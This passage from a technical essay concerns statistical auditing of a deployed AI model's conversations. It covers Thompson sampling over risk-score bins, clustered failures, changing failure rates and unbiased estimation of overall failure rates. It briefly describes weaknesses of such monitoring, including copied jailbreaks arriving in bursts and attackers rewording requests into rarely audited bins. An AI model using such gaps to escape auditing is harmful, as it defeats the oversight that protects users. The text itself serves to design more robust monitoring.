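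The ratio is much larger than the average cluster size because cluster sizes vary a lot. At a = 0.8, 45% of background failures trigger no further failures, while a few start very large clusters. A failure picked at random belongs to a cluster of 25 on average.

Values this high occur online. Koyama and Shinomoto (2020), in *The statistical physics of discovering exogenous and endogenous factors*, fitted a model of this type to comments about the coronavirus in a Reddit news forum. For two separate weeks they estimated a at 0.84 and 0.81, with memory times of about 27 and 41 minutes. These data are comments, not model failures, but a jailbreak could spread through similar forums.

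To estimate a from counts, Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, use

a ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

For bin 2 this gives 0.71. The counting period has to be much longer than the memory time, because a short period splits clusters and makes the estimate of *a* too low. In their main simulation, Hardiman and Bouchaud used 4,500 periods, each 20 times the memory time. A team with weekly audits gets only 52 counts a year, so its estimate would be very rough.

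The Hawkes model also fits copied jailbreaks better than bugs. Users who copy a jailbreak trigger further failures, whereas failures from a bug only share a cause. The model may still describe how bug failures cluster, but its parameter a would no longer measure copying.

### How a burst misleads the auditors

Suppose the auditors find twelve failures in their first audit of bin 2, the developer fixes the cause the next day, and the bin produces no more failures. With the prior from the simulations, the posterior mean falls back to the audit price C only when

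C × exposure = number of failures found

At a price of 3, this takes four sweeps of exposure, or 32 audits, so the auditors would read the bin in most weeks for about seven months after the fix. By the time they lost interest, they would have spent as much on the bin as its twelve failures were worth.

With a fixed budget, the burst also draws reviewers away from other bins. A team that can read one bin a week would prefer bin 2 to a well-studied bin 7 for about eleven weeks, missing about one failure in bin 7 each week.

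Clustering can also make a bad bin look safe. Suppose bin 7 still averages one failure per audit, but its failures arrive in clusters of five, each within a single week. A cluster appears once in five audits on average, so the chance that an audit finds no failures is 82%, compared with 37% if failures were independent. The chance of eight such audits in a row is 20%, compared with about 0.03% for independent failures. After those eight audits, Thompson sampling would rarely return to the bin.

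### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to count causes instead of failures. Bin 2 then has one recorded event, and two blank audits, instead of 31, bring its posterior mean below 3. If causes arise independently, the Poisson assumption holds again.

If the team counts causes instead of failures, reviewers have to decide which failures share a cause, which may take longer than recognising the failures. The audit price also has to be expressed in causes. A prompt that harms 10,000 users then counts the same as one that harms a single user. The team could multiply each drawn rate by the average number of failures per cause, but one or two causes are too few to estimate that average well.

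Software can group events by their timing alone. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) gives each event a probability of having come from each earlier one, and tests the method on South Korea's 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease. The method estimated that the first patient infected 27.5 people, and contact tracing had found 26. The method did much worse on five documented infections from late in the outbreak, assigning only 17% of the probability to the correct group of patients. Auditors can also compare the wording of conversations, which should be a better guide than timing.

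A negative binomial model still describes the count of failures, but lets the rate vary from round to round. If the average count is m, the variance is m + m²/k, so a smaller k means stronger clustering. If a bin's true rate is exactly 3, an audit finds 0.375 failures on average. Under the Poisson model, the chance of finding twelve or more in one audit is about one in a hundred trillion. Under the negative binomial model with k = 0.1, it is about one in 450, so a burst is no longer overwhelming evidence of a high long-run rate.

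But the team has to estimate k, which is hard before it has seen several bursts, and the update is no longer two additions per bin. As a rough substitute, the team can divide both the failures and the exposure by the variance-to-mean ratio. After twelve audits, bin 2 then counts as having one failure in one audit, and the chance that its rate is above 3 drops from 99.7% to 63%. Thompson sampling would skip it in more than a third of weeks. Neither method uses the order of the audits, so a burst last week and one a year ago have the same effect.

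A Hawkes model does use the order. If the memory time is one week, the extra rate from a burst falls by 63% in each week without new failures, and less than 2% remains after four weeks. The auditors could leave bin 2 within about a month of the fix.

But a Hawkes model needs a lot of data. In *A new method for augmenting short time series*, Utkarsh, Shah and colleagues (2026) simulated events from Hawkes and Poisson processes and tried to tell them apart. They often couldn't do so clearly from a single series of 30 events, but could when they combined ten similar series. Short records also tended to favour the Poisson model even when the events came from a Hawkes process, so a team that finds no sign of clustering in a few dozen failures should not conclude there is none. At one failure per weekly audit, a single bin would take 30 weeks to produce 30 failures.

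More flexible versions of the Hawkes model need far more events. Yang, Etesami and colleagues (2018) report in *Nonparametric Hawkes Processes* that one earlier method, which does not fix the shape of the triggering curve in advance, required over 100,000 events of each type for good results. *An estimation procedure for the Hawkes process* (2015) approximates the model with a time series of counts per period, which would suit a team that records only weekly totals.

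A Hawkes model also depends on failures that the auditors may never have seen. If they skipped bin 2 last week, they don't know whether anything there triggered this week's failures. A developer with logs can have reviewers go back and check bin 2 for that week, but that adds to their work.

### Filling the gaps with simulated failures

Chiang and Mohler (2020), in *Hawkes Process Multi-armed Bandits for Disaster Search and Rescue*, deal with such gaps by simulating the missing events. Their searcher divides a city into a grid of 100 cells and repeatedly chooses a few to visit, seeing only the events that occur in those cells during the visit. The aim is to find as many events as possible. The rule is an upper-confidence-bound method, not Thompson sampling, and works as follows:

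1. For each visited cell, draw 50 plausible sets of Hawkes parameters from their posterior.
2. For each set, simulate the events that might occur in the cell after the searcher leaves.
3. Score every cell by the average of its 50 current event rates plus a multiple of their standard deviation, then smooth the scores across neighbouring cells.
4. Add these scores, with a chosen weight, to those from an ordinary bandit rule, and pick cells at random with a preference for high totals.
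5. After the next visit to a cell, keep the simulated history that makes the newly observed events most probable, and add it to the cell's record.

The last step treats invented events as real ones when the rule next estimates the parameters. This probably makes the estimates look more certain than they are. An audit team could adapt the method to Thompson sampling by picking one of the 50 simulated histories at random for each bin and using that history's current rate as the draw.

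Chiang and Mohler first tested the rule on simulated events with extreme clustering. In the main setting, each event triggered 0.99 others on average, after an average delay of just under three hours, and the searcher visited five cells for five hours at a time. The Hawkes rule found many more events than the ordinary rules in most settings. It lost its advantage when triggering was too weak, or when the delays were too short or too long compared with a visit. For weekly audits, this suggests a Hawkes model would help little with bursts that end within a day.

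The second test used 4,315 flooding calls to Houston's 311 service line between 23 August and 2 October 2017, around the time of Hurricane Harvey. The searcher visited ten cells for 20 hours at a time. The table shows the average share of calls found over ten runs with different starting cells.

| Rule | Share of calls found |
|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 17.7% |
| Basic upper-confidence rule | 19.0% |
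| Basic rule with Hawkes scores | 21.2% |
| Basic rule with smoothed Hawkes scores | 21.8% |
| Spatial upper-confidence rule | 24.7% |
| Spatial rule with smoothed Hawkes scores | 25.5% |

The spatial rule, which uses a Gaussian process to share information between neighbouring cells, improved on the basic rule by 30% without any Hawkes model. Adding Hawkes scores improved the basic rule by 12% but the spatial rule by only 3%, or about 32 more calls. For these data, sharing information between neighbouring cells helped much more than modelling how calls cluster in time.

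Even the 3% may be too high. Chiang and Mohler tried many settings for each rule and reported the best result on the same calls. When the weight on the Hawkes scores is close to zero, the combined rule is almost the same as the spatial rule, so a thorough search could hardly make the combined rule look worse. An audit team can't repeat its year with different weights to find the best one, and other weights did much worse. With the other settings unchanged, raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 cut the share of calls found from 25.5% to 20.6%, and lowering it to 0.1 cut the share to 19.3%.

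### A passing cluster or a lasting change

Suppose bin 2 has produced about one failure in 16 audits, and this week's audit finds twelve. The auditors should soon move on if these failures are a temporary cluster, but they should keep reading if an update has made the model worse.

Statistical models can make either mistake. Koyama and Shinomoto show that when a is above about 0.29 (a variance-to-mean ratio of 2), a method that allows for a changing rate but not for triggering can detect rate changes that never happened. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) joined two simulated records that both had a = 0.5 but whose background rates differed by 40%. Fitting a Hawkes model with a constant background rate to the joined record gave an estimate of a = 0.9, because such a model can account for the lasting shift only as triggering.

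The exact times of failures can help distinguish triggering from a rise in the background rate, since a triggered failure tends to come soon after the one that caused it. Sornette simulated bursts in which each event temporarily triggered 1.35 others instead of 0.65, and compared them with fivefold surges in the background rate. The method detected 71% of the triggered bursts and mistook only 0.5% of the surges for triggering. But the records typically contained hundreds of events, and the method was given the true memory time. In a simpler version of the test, assuming twice the true memory time raised the false alarm rate from 4% to 34%. Koyama and Shinomoto find that their method can't separate triggering from outside changes when both happen on similar time scales.

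Twelve failures are far too few for such a test, and both kinds of burst in Sornette's simulations were temporary. The auditors can learn more by looking at the conversations and choosing their next audits well.

Auditors should first group the twelve failures by cause and rerun each prompt several times. If eleven share a prompt that no longer causes the failure, the cluster has probably passed. If the prompt still causes it, the problem will last until the developer fixes it, even though it has only one cause. Twelve unrelated failures would point to a broader change in the model or its users. Reading logged conversations from just before and after the latest update could then show whether the failures began with that update.

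The team should also read fresh random samples from bin 2 for a few weeks, whatever rates Thompson sampling draws. If failures are independent and the bin has a lasting rate of one failure per audit, three audits in a row would find nothing only 5% of the time. By running those three audits, the team would give up the equivalent of 1.1 failures, but it would use far fewer audits than the 31 that the unmodified histogram would require.

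Audits that find no failures are weaker evidence if the bin is prone to clusters. If a cluster of five failures occurs once every five audits on average, three audits in a row will find nothing 55% of the time. Such a run can show that the current burst is over, but not that the next one is far off. If the fresh samples keep revealing failures with new causes, the rate has probably changed, and the team needs a method that gives less weight to old audits.

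## When failure rates change after deployment

Grant and colleagues assume that each point on the axis keeps the same failure rate in every round, so their histogram gives a two-year-old audit as much weight as last week's. Updates, new users, attackers and the repairs that follow an audit can all change a deployed model's failure rates.

### Four sources of change

An update to the model, or to the software and hardware around it, can change failure rates overnight. The developer knows the date of the update, but outside auditors may not. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 the same questions every day for about a month. On six days in September 2026, the model gave a later knowledge cutoff than usual, wrote comments that were about 16% longer, and gave a score of zero about twice as often. Its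 answers then returned to their earlier pattern. Outside auditors could ask a fixed set of questions every day to detect changes like these.

A shift in users is usually more gradual, and it can change where conversations fall on the axis as well as the failure rates. Suppose position on the axis is a percentile rank, and a new school year brings many harmless homework questions with low risk scores. Riskier conversations then move up the ranking, and the old counts for bin 7 describe conversations that now fall partly in bin 8. The team can prevent this by freezing the conversion from score to position and measuring exposure in conversations read. If the developer replaces the classifier that produces the scores, the team has to rescore its old conversations.

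Attackers respond to audits. If the developer bans accounts after finding failures in bin 7, attackers have a reason to reword their requests so that they fall in lower-scoring bins, which Thompson sampling now rarely samples. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) models options that lose value with use and recover with rest, and warns that ordinary Thompson sampling may fail to keep up with these changes. The failure rate in a range of bins would follow the same pattern if attackers left when reviewers arrived and returned later.

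Repairs lower the failure rate in the bins with the most evidence of failure. As with the burst in bin 2, the sampler keeps sending reviewers to a bin after the fix because of its old record. If bin 7 has produced 40 failures in 40 audits, it takes 67 audits that find no failures to bring its posterior mean below 3. The team can avoid most of these extra audits by resetting the bin's record on the day of the repair.

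### Bugs that came and went within weeks

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's responses worse. One was a routing error, which Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates from 5 August to 4 September. It affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, and its impact grew from 29 August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. A server misconfiguration corrupted some output between 25 August and 2 September, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

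Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying the bugs were hard to find because its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations.

A similar case followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding tool to three product changes:

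| Change | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to write shorter answers, which hurt coding quality | 16 April | 20 April |

Each change affected "a different slice of traffic on a different schedule", so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

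These failures reduced quality and did not produce dangerous outputs, but a safety failure could appear and disappear just as quickly. The idle-session bug would be easy to find on an axis of idle time, because all of its failures occur in sessions idle for more than an hour, but not necessarily on an axis of risk score.

### What a fixed rate costs

Suppose eight audits of bin 2 have found no failures when an update raises its failure rate to 8, as high as bin 7's. Bin 2 has a 0.8% chance of being audited each round, so its first audit after the update comes after 123 rounds on average. In that time the team gives up a net reward of 0.625 per round, or about 77 failures in total.

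The delay continues after the first audit, which has a 37% chance of finding nothing. If it finds one failure, the record is one failure in nine audits, and the chance of another audit in the next round is only 5%. If the problem lasted about four weeks, like the routing error, the auditors would have a 3% chance of auditing the bin even once before the problem ended.

Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) study this effect in other bandit rules in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*. In one example, an option gives a reward of 0 for the first half of the rounds and 1 for the second half, while another always gives one half. An ε-greedy rule that explores more before the change also collects more zeros, which it later has to outweigh. They prove that with a single change, the rule's worst-case loss over T rounds is at least T/8, whatever the value of ε. The auditors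 have the same problem. After four blank audits instead of eight, the average wait for bin 2 would have been 22 rounds, so more auditing before the change slows the response to it.

### Discounting old audits

Discounting shrinks the weight of every past audit by a factor γ in each round. For each bin, the team updates its count of failures and its count of audits as follows:

H ← γH + failures found this round

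N ← γN + 1 if the team audited the bin this round, or γN if it did not

The posterior is still a Gamma distribution with parameters α + H and β + NΔ. With γ = 0.95, an audit loses half its weight in about 14 rounds, and even if the team reads a bin every week, its record carries the weight of at most 20 audits.

In *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, Raj and Kalyani (2017) apply this rule to options that succeed or fail, using Beta distributions. They discount every option in every round, chosen or not. An earlier method discounted only the chosen option, which suits problems where options change only when someone uses them. Repairs after an audit roughly fit that description, but an update can change a bin that nobody is reading, so auditors need to discount unread bins too.

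If bin 2's record is worth eight blank audits when its failure rate rises, the chance of an audit after k further rounds without one is

P(χ²₁ > 1 + 6 × 0.95^k)

This chance is 0.8% at first, 3.2% after 10 rounds, 7.6% after 20 and 18% after 40. The average wait for the first audit falls from 123 rounds to about 21.

A team that has used the discount from the start would rarely build up a record that strong. In the long run, it would return about once every nine rounds to a bin that never fails, and a new failure there would go unread for seven or eight rounds on average. But reading seven such bins would make the team miss about 15 failures a year that it would have found in other bins. Under the basic method, reading the same bins would make it miss about 13 in the first year and far fewer in each later year.

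The formula above does not discount the prior. The version in *Sequential Bayesian Analysis of Multivariate Count Data* (2016) discounts the whole distribution, so α becomes γα plus the new count and β becomes γβ plus the new exposure. This works when new counts arrive in every period, but it can fail for a bin that nobody reads. The mean stays the same while the shape parameter α shrinks towards zero, which puts almost all the probability near a rate of zero. If bin 2 went unread, its chance of an audit would rise to about 4% after about 40 rounds and then fall to 1.4% after 90, so forgetting would eventually make the auditors less likely to return to it.

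*Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* (2016) describes the same shrinking and corrects it by discounting less when the shape parameter is small. That suits network traffic, where a zero is a real observation. Auditors who did this would keep the records of blank bins longest, and those are the ones they most need to forget. A better method is to discount only the evidence and keep the prior fixed. In the tutorial by Russo and colleagues, the version for changing systems also falls back on a fixed distribution. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023), which uses bell-shaped distributions, instead caps the variance.

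### Windows, reserved audits and restarts

A sliding window gives full weight to audits from the most recent rounds and none to earlier ones. Suppose the window is 20 rounds long and bin 2 had its eight blank audits in the eight rounds before the change. The chance of auditing bin 2 again stays at 0.8% for 13 rounds, then rises quickly to 32% as the old audits leave the window.

No window length is ideal, because a short window makes the team keep relearning what it knew and a long one keeps outdated audits. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that an upper-confidence rule with a sliding window of any length can have a loss of order T^(2/3) or more, ignoring logarithmic factors. Other methods keep the loss near √T when there is at most one change. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) attributes a better rate to sliding windows, of order √(LT)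 for L stable periods. The results are compatible because the better rate depends on a fixed gap between the best option and the others. Neither result covers Thompson sampling over a histogram.

The team can also reserve some audits regardless of the posterior. For example, it could add one of the seven bins other than bin 7 to each week's plan. If it picks the bin at random, it takes seven rounds on average to reach a bin with a new failure. If it takes the bins in turn, the average is four rounds and the maximum is seven. Attackers could learn a fixed order, but shuffling the order in each cycle raises the average only to about 4.6 rounds. Random audits also help the team measure how common failures are.

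Finally, when the team learns of a change, it can restart by erasing the records. Every bin then has a 32% chance of an audit in the next round.

| Rule | Average wait for the first audit, in rounds | Chance of an audit within four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 123 | 3% |
| Discount factor of 0.95 | 21 | 4% |
| Window of 20 rounds | 20 | 3% |
| One other bin a week, at random | 7 | 46% |
| One other bin a week, in turn | 4 | 57% |
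| Restart on the day of the change | 3 | 78% |

Discounting and windows barely help with a problem that lasts a month if the bin already has a strong clean record. Reserved audits work much better, and they miss only slightly more failures than long-term discounting. If the seven bins never fail, auditing one of them each week means finding about 20 fewer failures a year. Skipping every fourth week would reduce that loss to 15, the same as with discounting, and the average wait for a bin's next audit would be about five rounds.

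But reserved audits don't weaken the old evidence. If one of them finds a failure in bin 2, the chance of a follow-up in the next round is still only 5% without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.95 and an audit about every seven rounds, the chance is around 30%. A team should therefore use both reserved audits and discounting, or at least follow up any failure in a bin that used to be clean.

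Restarts have the shortest wait, but they require the team to know about the change, and they erase useful evidence about bin 7. They are also wasteful if updates are frequent. A team that restarted every four weeks would lose the equivalent of 2.8 failures per period on seven bins that never fail, while the most it could gain from bin 7 in that time is 2.5.

*Quick-Draw Bandits* (Everett, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that if there are at least as many options as rounds before everything changes, the first results are out of date by the time the player has tried every option once. A team that reads two of 16 bins a week would have this problem with monthly updates, because it needs eight weeks to cover all the bins. The paper's method estimates each option partly from its neighbours, giving less weight to results that are older or farther away along the axis. A recent audit of bin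 6 could therefore help estimate the failure rate in bin 7. On an advertising dataset, the method did 65% better than the next-best one. In auditing, it would have the same weakness as other linked models when neighbouring bins have very different failure rates.

### Waiting for evidence before forgetting

Discounting old results wastes data when the success rates haven't changed. Gulati, Wang and Au (2026), in *When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?*, therefore keep both a complete and a discounted record for each option, and use only the complete one until there is strong evidence of a change. They measure this evidence by comparing how well the results fit a single success rate with how well they fit a rate that changes once. With K options, the evidence has to reach K/δ before the discounted record can affect any choice. If the rates never change and the prior on them is correct, the chance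 of ever leaving the complete record is at most δ.

The test allowed forgetting for only one option across all 1,820 simulated problems without change. For problems with change, the table shows the average regret per round, measured against the best option in each round.

| Rule | 16,380 generated problems | 4,500 runs based on earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record only | 0.049 | 0.216 |
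| Forgetting without permission | 0.054 | 0.141 |
| Forgetting after evidence of change | 0.039 | 0.153 |

Requiring evidence cut regret by 28% in the first set of problems and raised it by 8% in the second. The method ranked 9.7 out of 17 on average in the second set, so it is not a general solution to changing rates.

A similar test for the histogram would help most when a bin has a long clean record. With eight bins and δ at 5%, the evidence has to reach 160. Suppose bin 2 has had eight blank audits and then produces exactly one failure per audit. Even if the test is given the time of the change, it needs 14 more audits to reach 160, while the ordinary posterior mean passes 3 after five. If the change instead comes after 100 blank audits, the test needs only two more audits, while the posterior mean needs 60.

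However, the test can use only the audits the team carries out. Gulati and colleagues do not force any exploration, and they state that their results do not guarantee enough samples of an option that has changed. For a bin with a 0.8% chance of an audit, the test would usually have no data for two years.

*Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (2026) starts from the idea that exploration should account for future information. What an auditor learns about a bin is worth less if an update will soon make it outdated. A team that knows the release schedule should therefore do most of its exploring just after an update.

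### Looking for shifts at several bin widths

The closest theory for a continuous axis is in *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (Nguyen, Gaucher and Vernade, 2025), which studies a continuum-armed bandit with rewards between 0 and 1. The average rewards can change from round to round, but neighbouring points always have similar averages.

Many changes don't matter to the player, so Nguyen and colleagues count only significant shifts. A point has significant regret over a period of n rounds if choosing it throughout would have lost at least log(T) × n^(2/3) compared with the best choice in each round. A significant shift happens when every point has had significant regret over some period since the last shift. Changes to the rest of the curve don't count as long as the best point stays good enough.

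Their algorithm works in blocks of 8, 64, 512 and more rounds, with 2, 4, 8 and more bins respectively. Within a block, it drops bins that perform poorly. A dropped bin may later become the best one, so the algorithm also schedules replays, which temporarily bring back every bin. A replay with two bins lasts eight rounds, and one with four bins lasts 64. In the 512-round block, a two-bin replay can start every eight rounds, with a probability of 25% at round 128 and about 13% near the end. If the algorithm has dropped every bin in the block, it treats this as a significant shift and starts again with two bins.

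Using bins of different widths reduces the number of rounds needed to look for change. Detecting a change of size D with K bins takes about K/D² rounds, so a change of 0.5 takes about 8 rounds with two bins and 32 with eight. Wide bins can therefore reveal large changes quickly, but detecting changes that affect only a small part of the axis requires narrow bins. Each result also counts towards every bin, of any width, that contains the chosen point.

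Nguyen and colleagues prove that the total regret is at most of order L^(1/3)T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, where L is the number of stable periods that the significant shifts create. The algorithm does not need to know L. The bound has this form because a stable period of T/L rounds adds about (T/L)^(2/3) to the regret, and there are L such periods. They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. With eight times as many periods, the bound doubles. If significant shifts continue at a steady rate, L grows in proportion to T, and the average loss per round never shrinks.

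Like Kleinberg's lower limit, the result does not transfer directly to the sensor model, where failures per round have no upper limit and a plan covers whole intervals. The audit price adds another difficulty, because it means that a uniform rise in the failure rate can change the best plan. Nguyen and colleagues count no shift when every point's reward rises by the same amount, because the best point stays the same. But if the failure rate rises from 1 to 5 everywhere and the price is 3, the best plan changes from reading nothing to reading everything.

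A team could meet two of the assumptions by treating each conversation as a round, with a reward of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. But the definition of a significant shift would then be far too demanding. A team that read 52,000 conversations in a year, all from a bin with a rate of 0.5 instead of bin 7, would miss about 390 failures. It would have to miss about 15,000 for the shift to count as significant.

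The theory also assumes that all changes are fixed in advance, so it does not cover attackers who respond to audits, or repairs made because of them. Nguyen and colleagues ran no experiments. The most useful idea for auditors is probably the replay, which would mean occasionally rereading the whole axis in a few wide bins.

### When evidence fades faster than it arrives

Russo and colleagues write that a slightly modified Thompson sampling remains effective if conditions change little while it is identifying good actions. Eight audits are usually enough for this in bin 7, but when failures are rare, identification can take longer than a model stays in use.

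Suppose a team reads 1,000 conversations a week, spread evenly over eight bins, with a weekly discount factor of 0.95. Each bin's record is worth at most 2,500 conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 fails, that record contains 0.25 failures on average. By the 3/n rule, the team can never rule out a rate below about 1.2 per 1,000 in a bin, however many years it reads. Without discounting, two years without a failure would lower that limit to about 0.23 per 1,000.

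Discounting also discards most of the evidence from the few failures the team finds. In the earlier example with a severity weight of 1,000, the first failure raised the chance of auditing its bin from about 32% to 80%. A year later, with a discount factor of 0.95, that failure would have 7% of its original weight, and the chance would have fallen to about 36%. If one conversation in 100,000 fails, the average wait for the next failure is 100 weeks, by which time the first would have less than 1% of its original weight.

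A discount factor closer to 1 preserves more evidence but responds more slowly to change. At 0.995, the record can hold up to 200 audits' worth of evidence, or 25,000 conversations per bin in this example. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, those conversations would contain an average of only 2.5 failures. The team already needs a separate histogram for each severity level, so it can also give each level its own discount factor. Evidence of common failures can fade within months. For severe failures, the team should keep the full record and rerun the prompts that caused them after each update. This can show whether an old failure still happens without waiting for a new one.

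## Finding failures versus measuring how common they are

Rerunning the prompts behind old failures can show whether a known problem persists, but it turns up no new problems and gives no estimate of how often the model fails overall. One audit budget may have to serve four aims:

- finding as many failures as possible
- finding different kinds of failure
- finding failures that the developer can do something about
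- estimating the overall failure rate

Reviewers may need to read different bins depending on which of these aims they have. Suppose the auditors have read eight samples from each bin. Bin 7 produced eight failures, all from a bug the developer already knows about, and bin 8 produced one failure of a kind nobody had seen before. A team that wants the most failures should return to bin 7, while a team that wants new kinds has more reason to read bin 8. If the team wants failures worth acting on, the choice depends on which ones the developer could fix. A team that wants the overall rate can't ignore bins 1 to 6, because they hold three quarters of the traffic.

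The reward used so far directs Thompson sampling only toward finding failures, even when it weights them by severity.

### Correcting for where the auditors looked

If a team reads bin 7 and a random one of the other seven bins each week, it will read 14,000 conversations in 56 weeks and find, on average, 56 failures in bin 7 and four elsewhere. The raw share of failures is then 60 in 14,000, or 4.3 per 1,000, which is almost three times the true overall rate of 1.5 per 1,000.

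The team can correct this by dividing each bin's failure count by the chance that the team would read that bin. Bin 7 had a chance of 1, so its 56 failures count as 56. The other bins each had a chance of one in seven, so the four failures found in them count as 28. The total of 84 estimates the failures in 56 full sweeps of 1,000 conversations each, a rate of 1.5 per 1,000. Statisticians call this method inverse propensity weighting or Horvitz–Thompson estimation, which is named after a different Thompson from the one in Thompson sampling.

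In this example, the targeted audits give a slightly more precise estimate than random reading. The weighted estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.28 per 1,000, compared with 0.33 for 14,000 conversations chosen at random from all traffic. Audit results vary most where failures are most common, so extra reading in bin 7 improves the estimate of the total and also finds more failures.

The advantage disappears if the team rarely reads the other bins. If it reads one of them only about once in ten weeks, each has a one in 70 chance of being read in a given week, so a failure found there counts as 70. Two times in three, the team finds no failures in them in 56 weeks and estimates the overall rate at about 1.0. Each failure it does find there adds 1.25 to the estimate. The weighted estimate is still correct on average, but its standard deviation is now 0.8.

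A prediction can reduce this variation. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) describes an estimator that uses the predicted count for every option that was not chosen. For the chosen option, it starts with the predicted count and adds the prediction error (actual minus predicted), divided by the chance of selection. The histogram's posterior mean from earlier rounds could supply the prediction. With a selection chance of one in seven, even a perfect prediction of the average would cut the variance by only 5% in a bin like bin 2, which averages 0.0625 failures per audit, compared with 46% in a bin that averages one. When failures are rare, most of the variation comes from whether an audit contains one, and predicting the average cannot remove that.

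### Why averaging the bins is not enough

The team could avoid weights by dividing each bin's failures by its exposure and averaging the eight rates. This works if the team fixes its schedule in advance. If it chooses what to read next based on what it has already found, these rates tend to be too low, as the title of *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) indicates.

For example, suppose the auditors audit bin 7 once and return for a second audit only if the first finds a failure. If the first audit finds none, which happens 37% of the time, the recorded rate stays at zero. If the first audit overstates the rate, the second tends to bring it back down. Because only high results get corrected, the recorded rate averages 6.5 instead of 8.

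*Online Multi-Armed Bandits with Adaptive Inference* (2021) adds that such averages need not follow a bell curve even in large samples, so the usual margins of error can also be wrong.

The histogram's posterior does not need this correction, because Bayes' rule gives the same posterior however the team chose its audits, as long as the choice depended only on the records and on chance. But the posterior's accuracy depends on its prior and the Poisson model, so a regulator who doubts the prior may reasonably ask for an estimate that is correct on average without a prior.

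### Selection chances under Thompson sampling

Weighting requires knowing how likely each bin was to be selected in the week of the audit. A rule that always picks the highest average or the highest optimistic estimate gives every bin a chance of either 0 or 1, so it provides no usable weights. Thompson sampling does better because its draws are random. If hours and stretches are unlimited, the earlier formula gives each bin's chance exactly. The chance is 32% for an unread bin and 0.8% for a bin with eight blank audits, so a failure found in the latter would count as about 123 failures.

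When hours or stretches are limited, a bin's chance of entering the plan depends on the draws for all the other bins. *Estimation Considerations in Contextual Bandits* (2017) approximates such chances by simulation because, although they are known in principle, calculating them requires integrating over many variables. An audit team could estimate them the same way each week, before reading anything, by repeating the draws and the choice of plan 10,000 times and recording how often each bin appears in the plan.

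The simulation takes little compute, but it doesn't work well for small chances. In the earlier example of a team that can read one bin a week, a bin with eight blank audits had about a one in 64,000 chance of being picked when bin 7's draw was 8. A simulation of 10,000 plans would never pick that bin 86% of the time, leaving the team with an estimated chance of zero, which it can't divide by. Replacing tiny chances with a fixed minimum keeps the weights small but makes the estimate biased.

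Changing the audits themselves is better. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) proposes mixing a fixed share of ordinary traffic into a targeted sample. If a team draws a tenth of the conversations it reads at random from all traffic, no conversation can have a weight above ten, relative to fully random reading. Small errors in the simulated chances then have little effect. The random sample also helps the team notice when failure rates change.

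### Finding unpaid tax while measuring it

The US Internal Revenue Service has the same two aims. It audits some tax returns to recover unpaid tax and a separate random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax people underreport. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues worked with the agency to test whether one set of audits could do both.

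Henderson and colleagues used the random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which they already knew every outcome. For each year, a method could select 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000, using up to 500 figures from each return. Results became available after a one-year delay, so the selections for 2008 used only the audits from 2006. All methods selected returns at random in the first two years. The researchers repeated the simulation on 20 random samples, each containing 80% of the returns.

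Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, first predicts how much tax each return underreports. In the two versions they highlight, it spends 80% of the budget on the returns with the highest predictions. It then sorts the other returns into bins by predicted risk. For each of the remaining 120 choices, it picks a bin at random, favouring the riskier ones, and then picks a return at random within that bin. Each bin has a minimum chance of being picked, which keeps the low-risk bins in the sample.

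The method sets each return's chance of being audited, so these chances are known exactly. If a bin receives 10% of the 120 choices and contains 2,000 returns, each return has a 12 in 2,000 chance of being chosen, and each one audited represents about 167 returns. The returns chosen for their high predictions were certain to be audited, so each represents only itself.

The greedy method audits the returns with the highest predictions and estimates the average from its model's predictions for the whole pool. The table compares it with the binned method and several others. Bias is the average error of the estimate, and spread is its standard deviation across the 20 samples, both as a percentage of the true average.

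| Method | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Greedy | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Upper-confidence rule | $42.4M | 15.3% | 9.4% |
| Greedy with 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Greedy with 10% random, estimate from the random part | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Binned, version 1 | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Binned, version 2 | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% |

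The binned method recovered more than three times as much as random audits and almost removed the bias. The confidence intervals for all the targeted methods overlap, so the $2.1 million gap between the greedy method and the first binned version may be due to chance.

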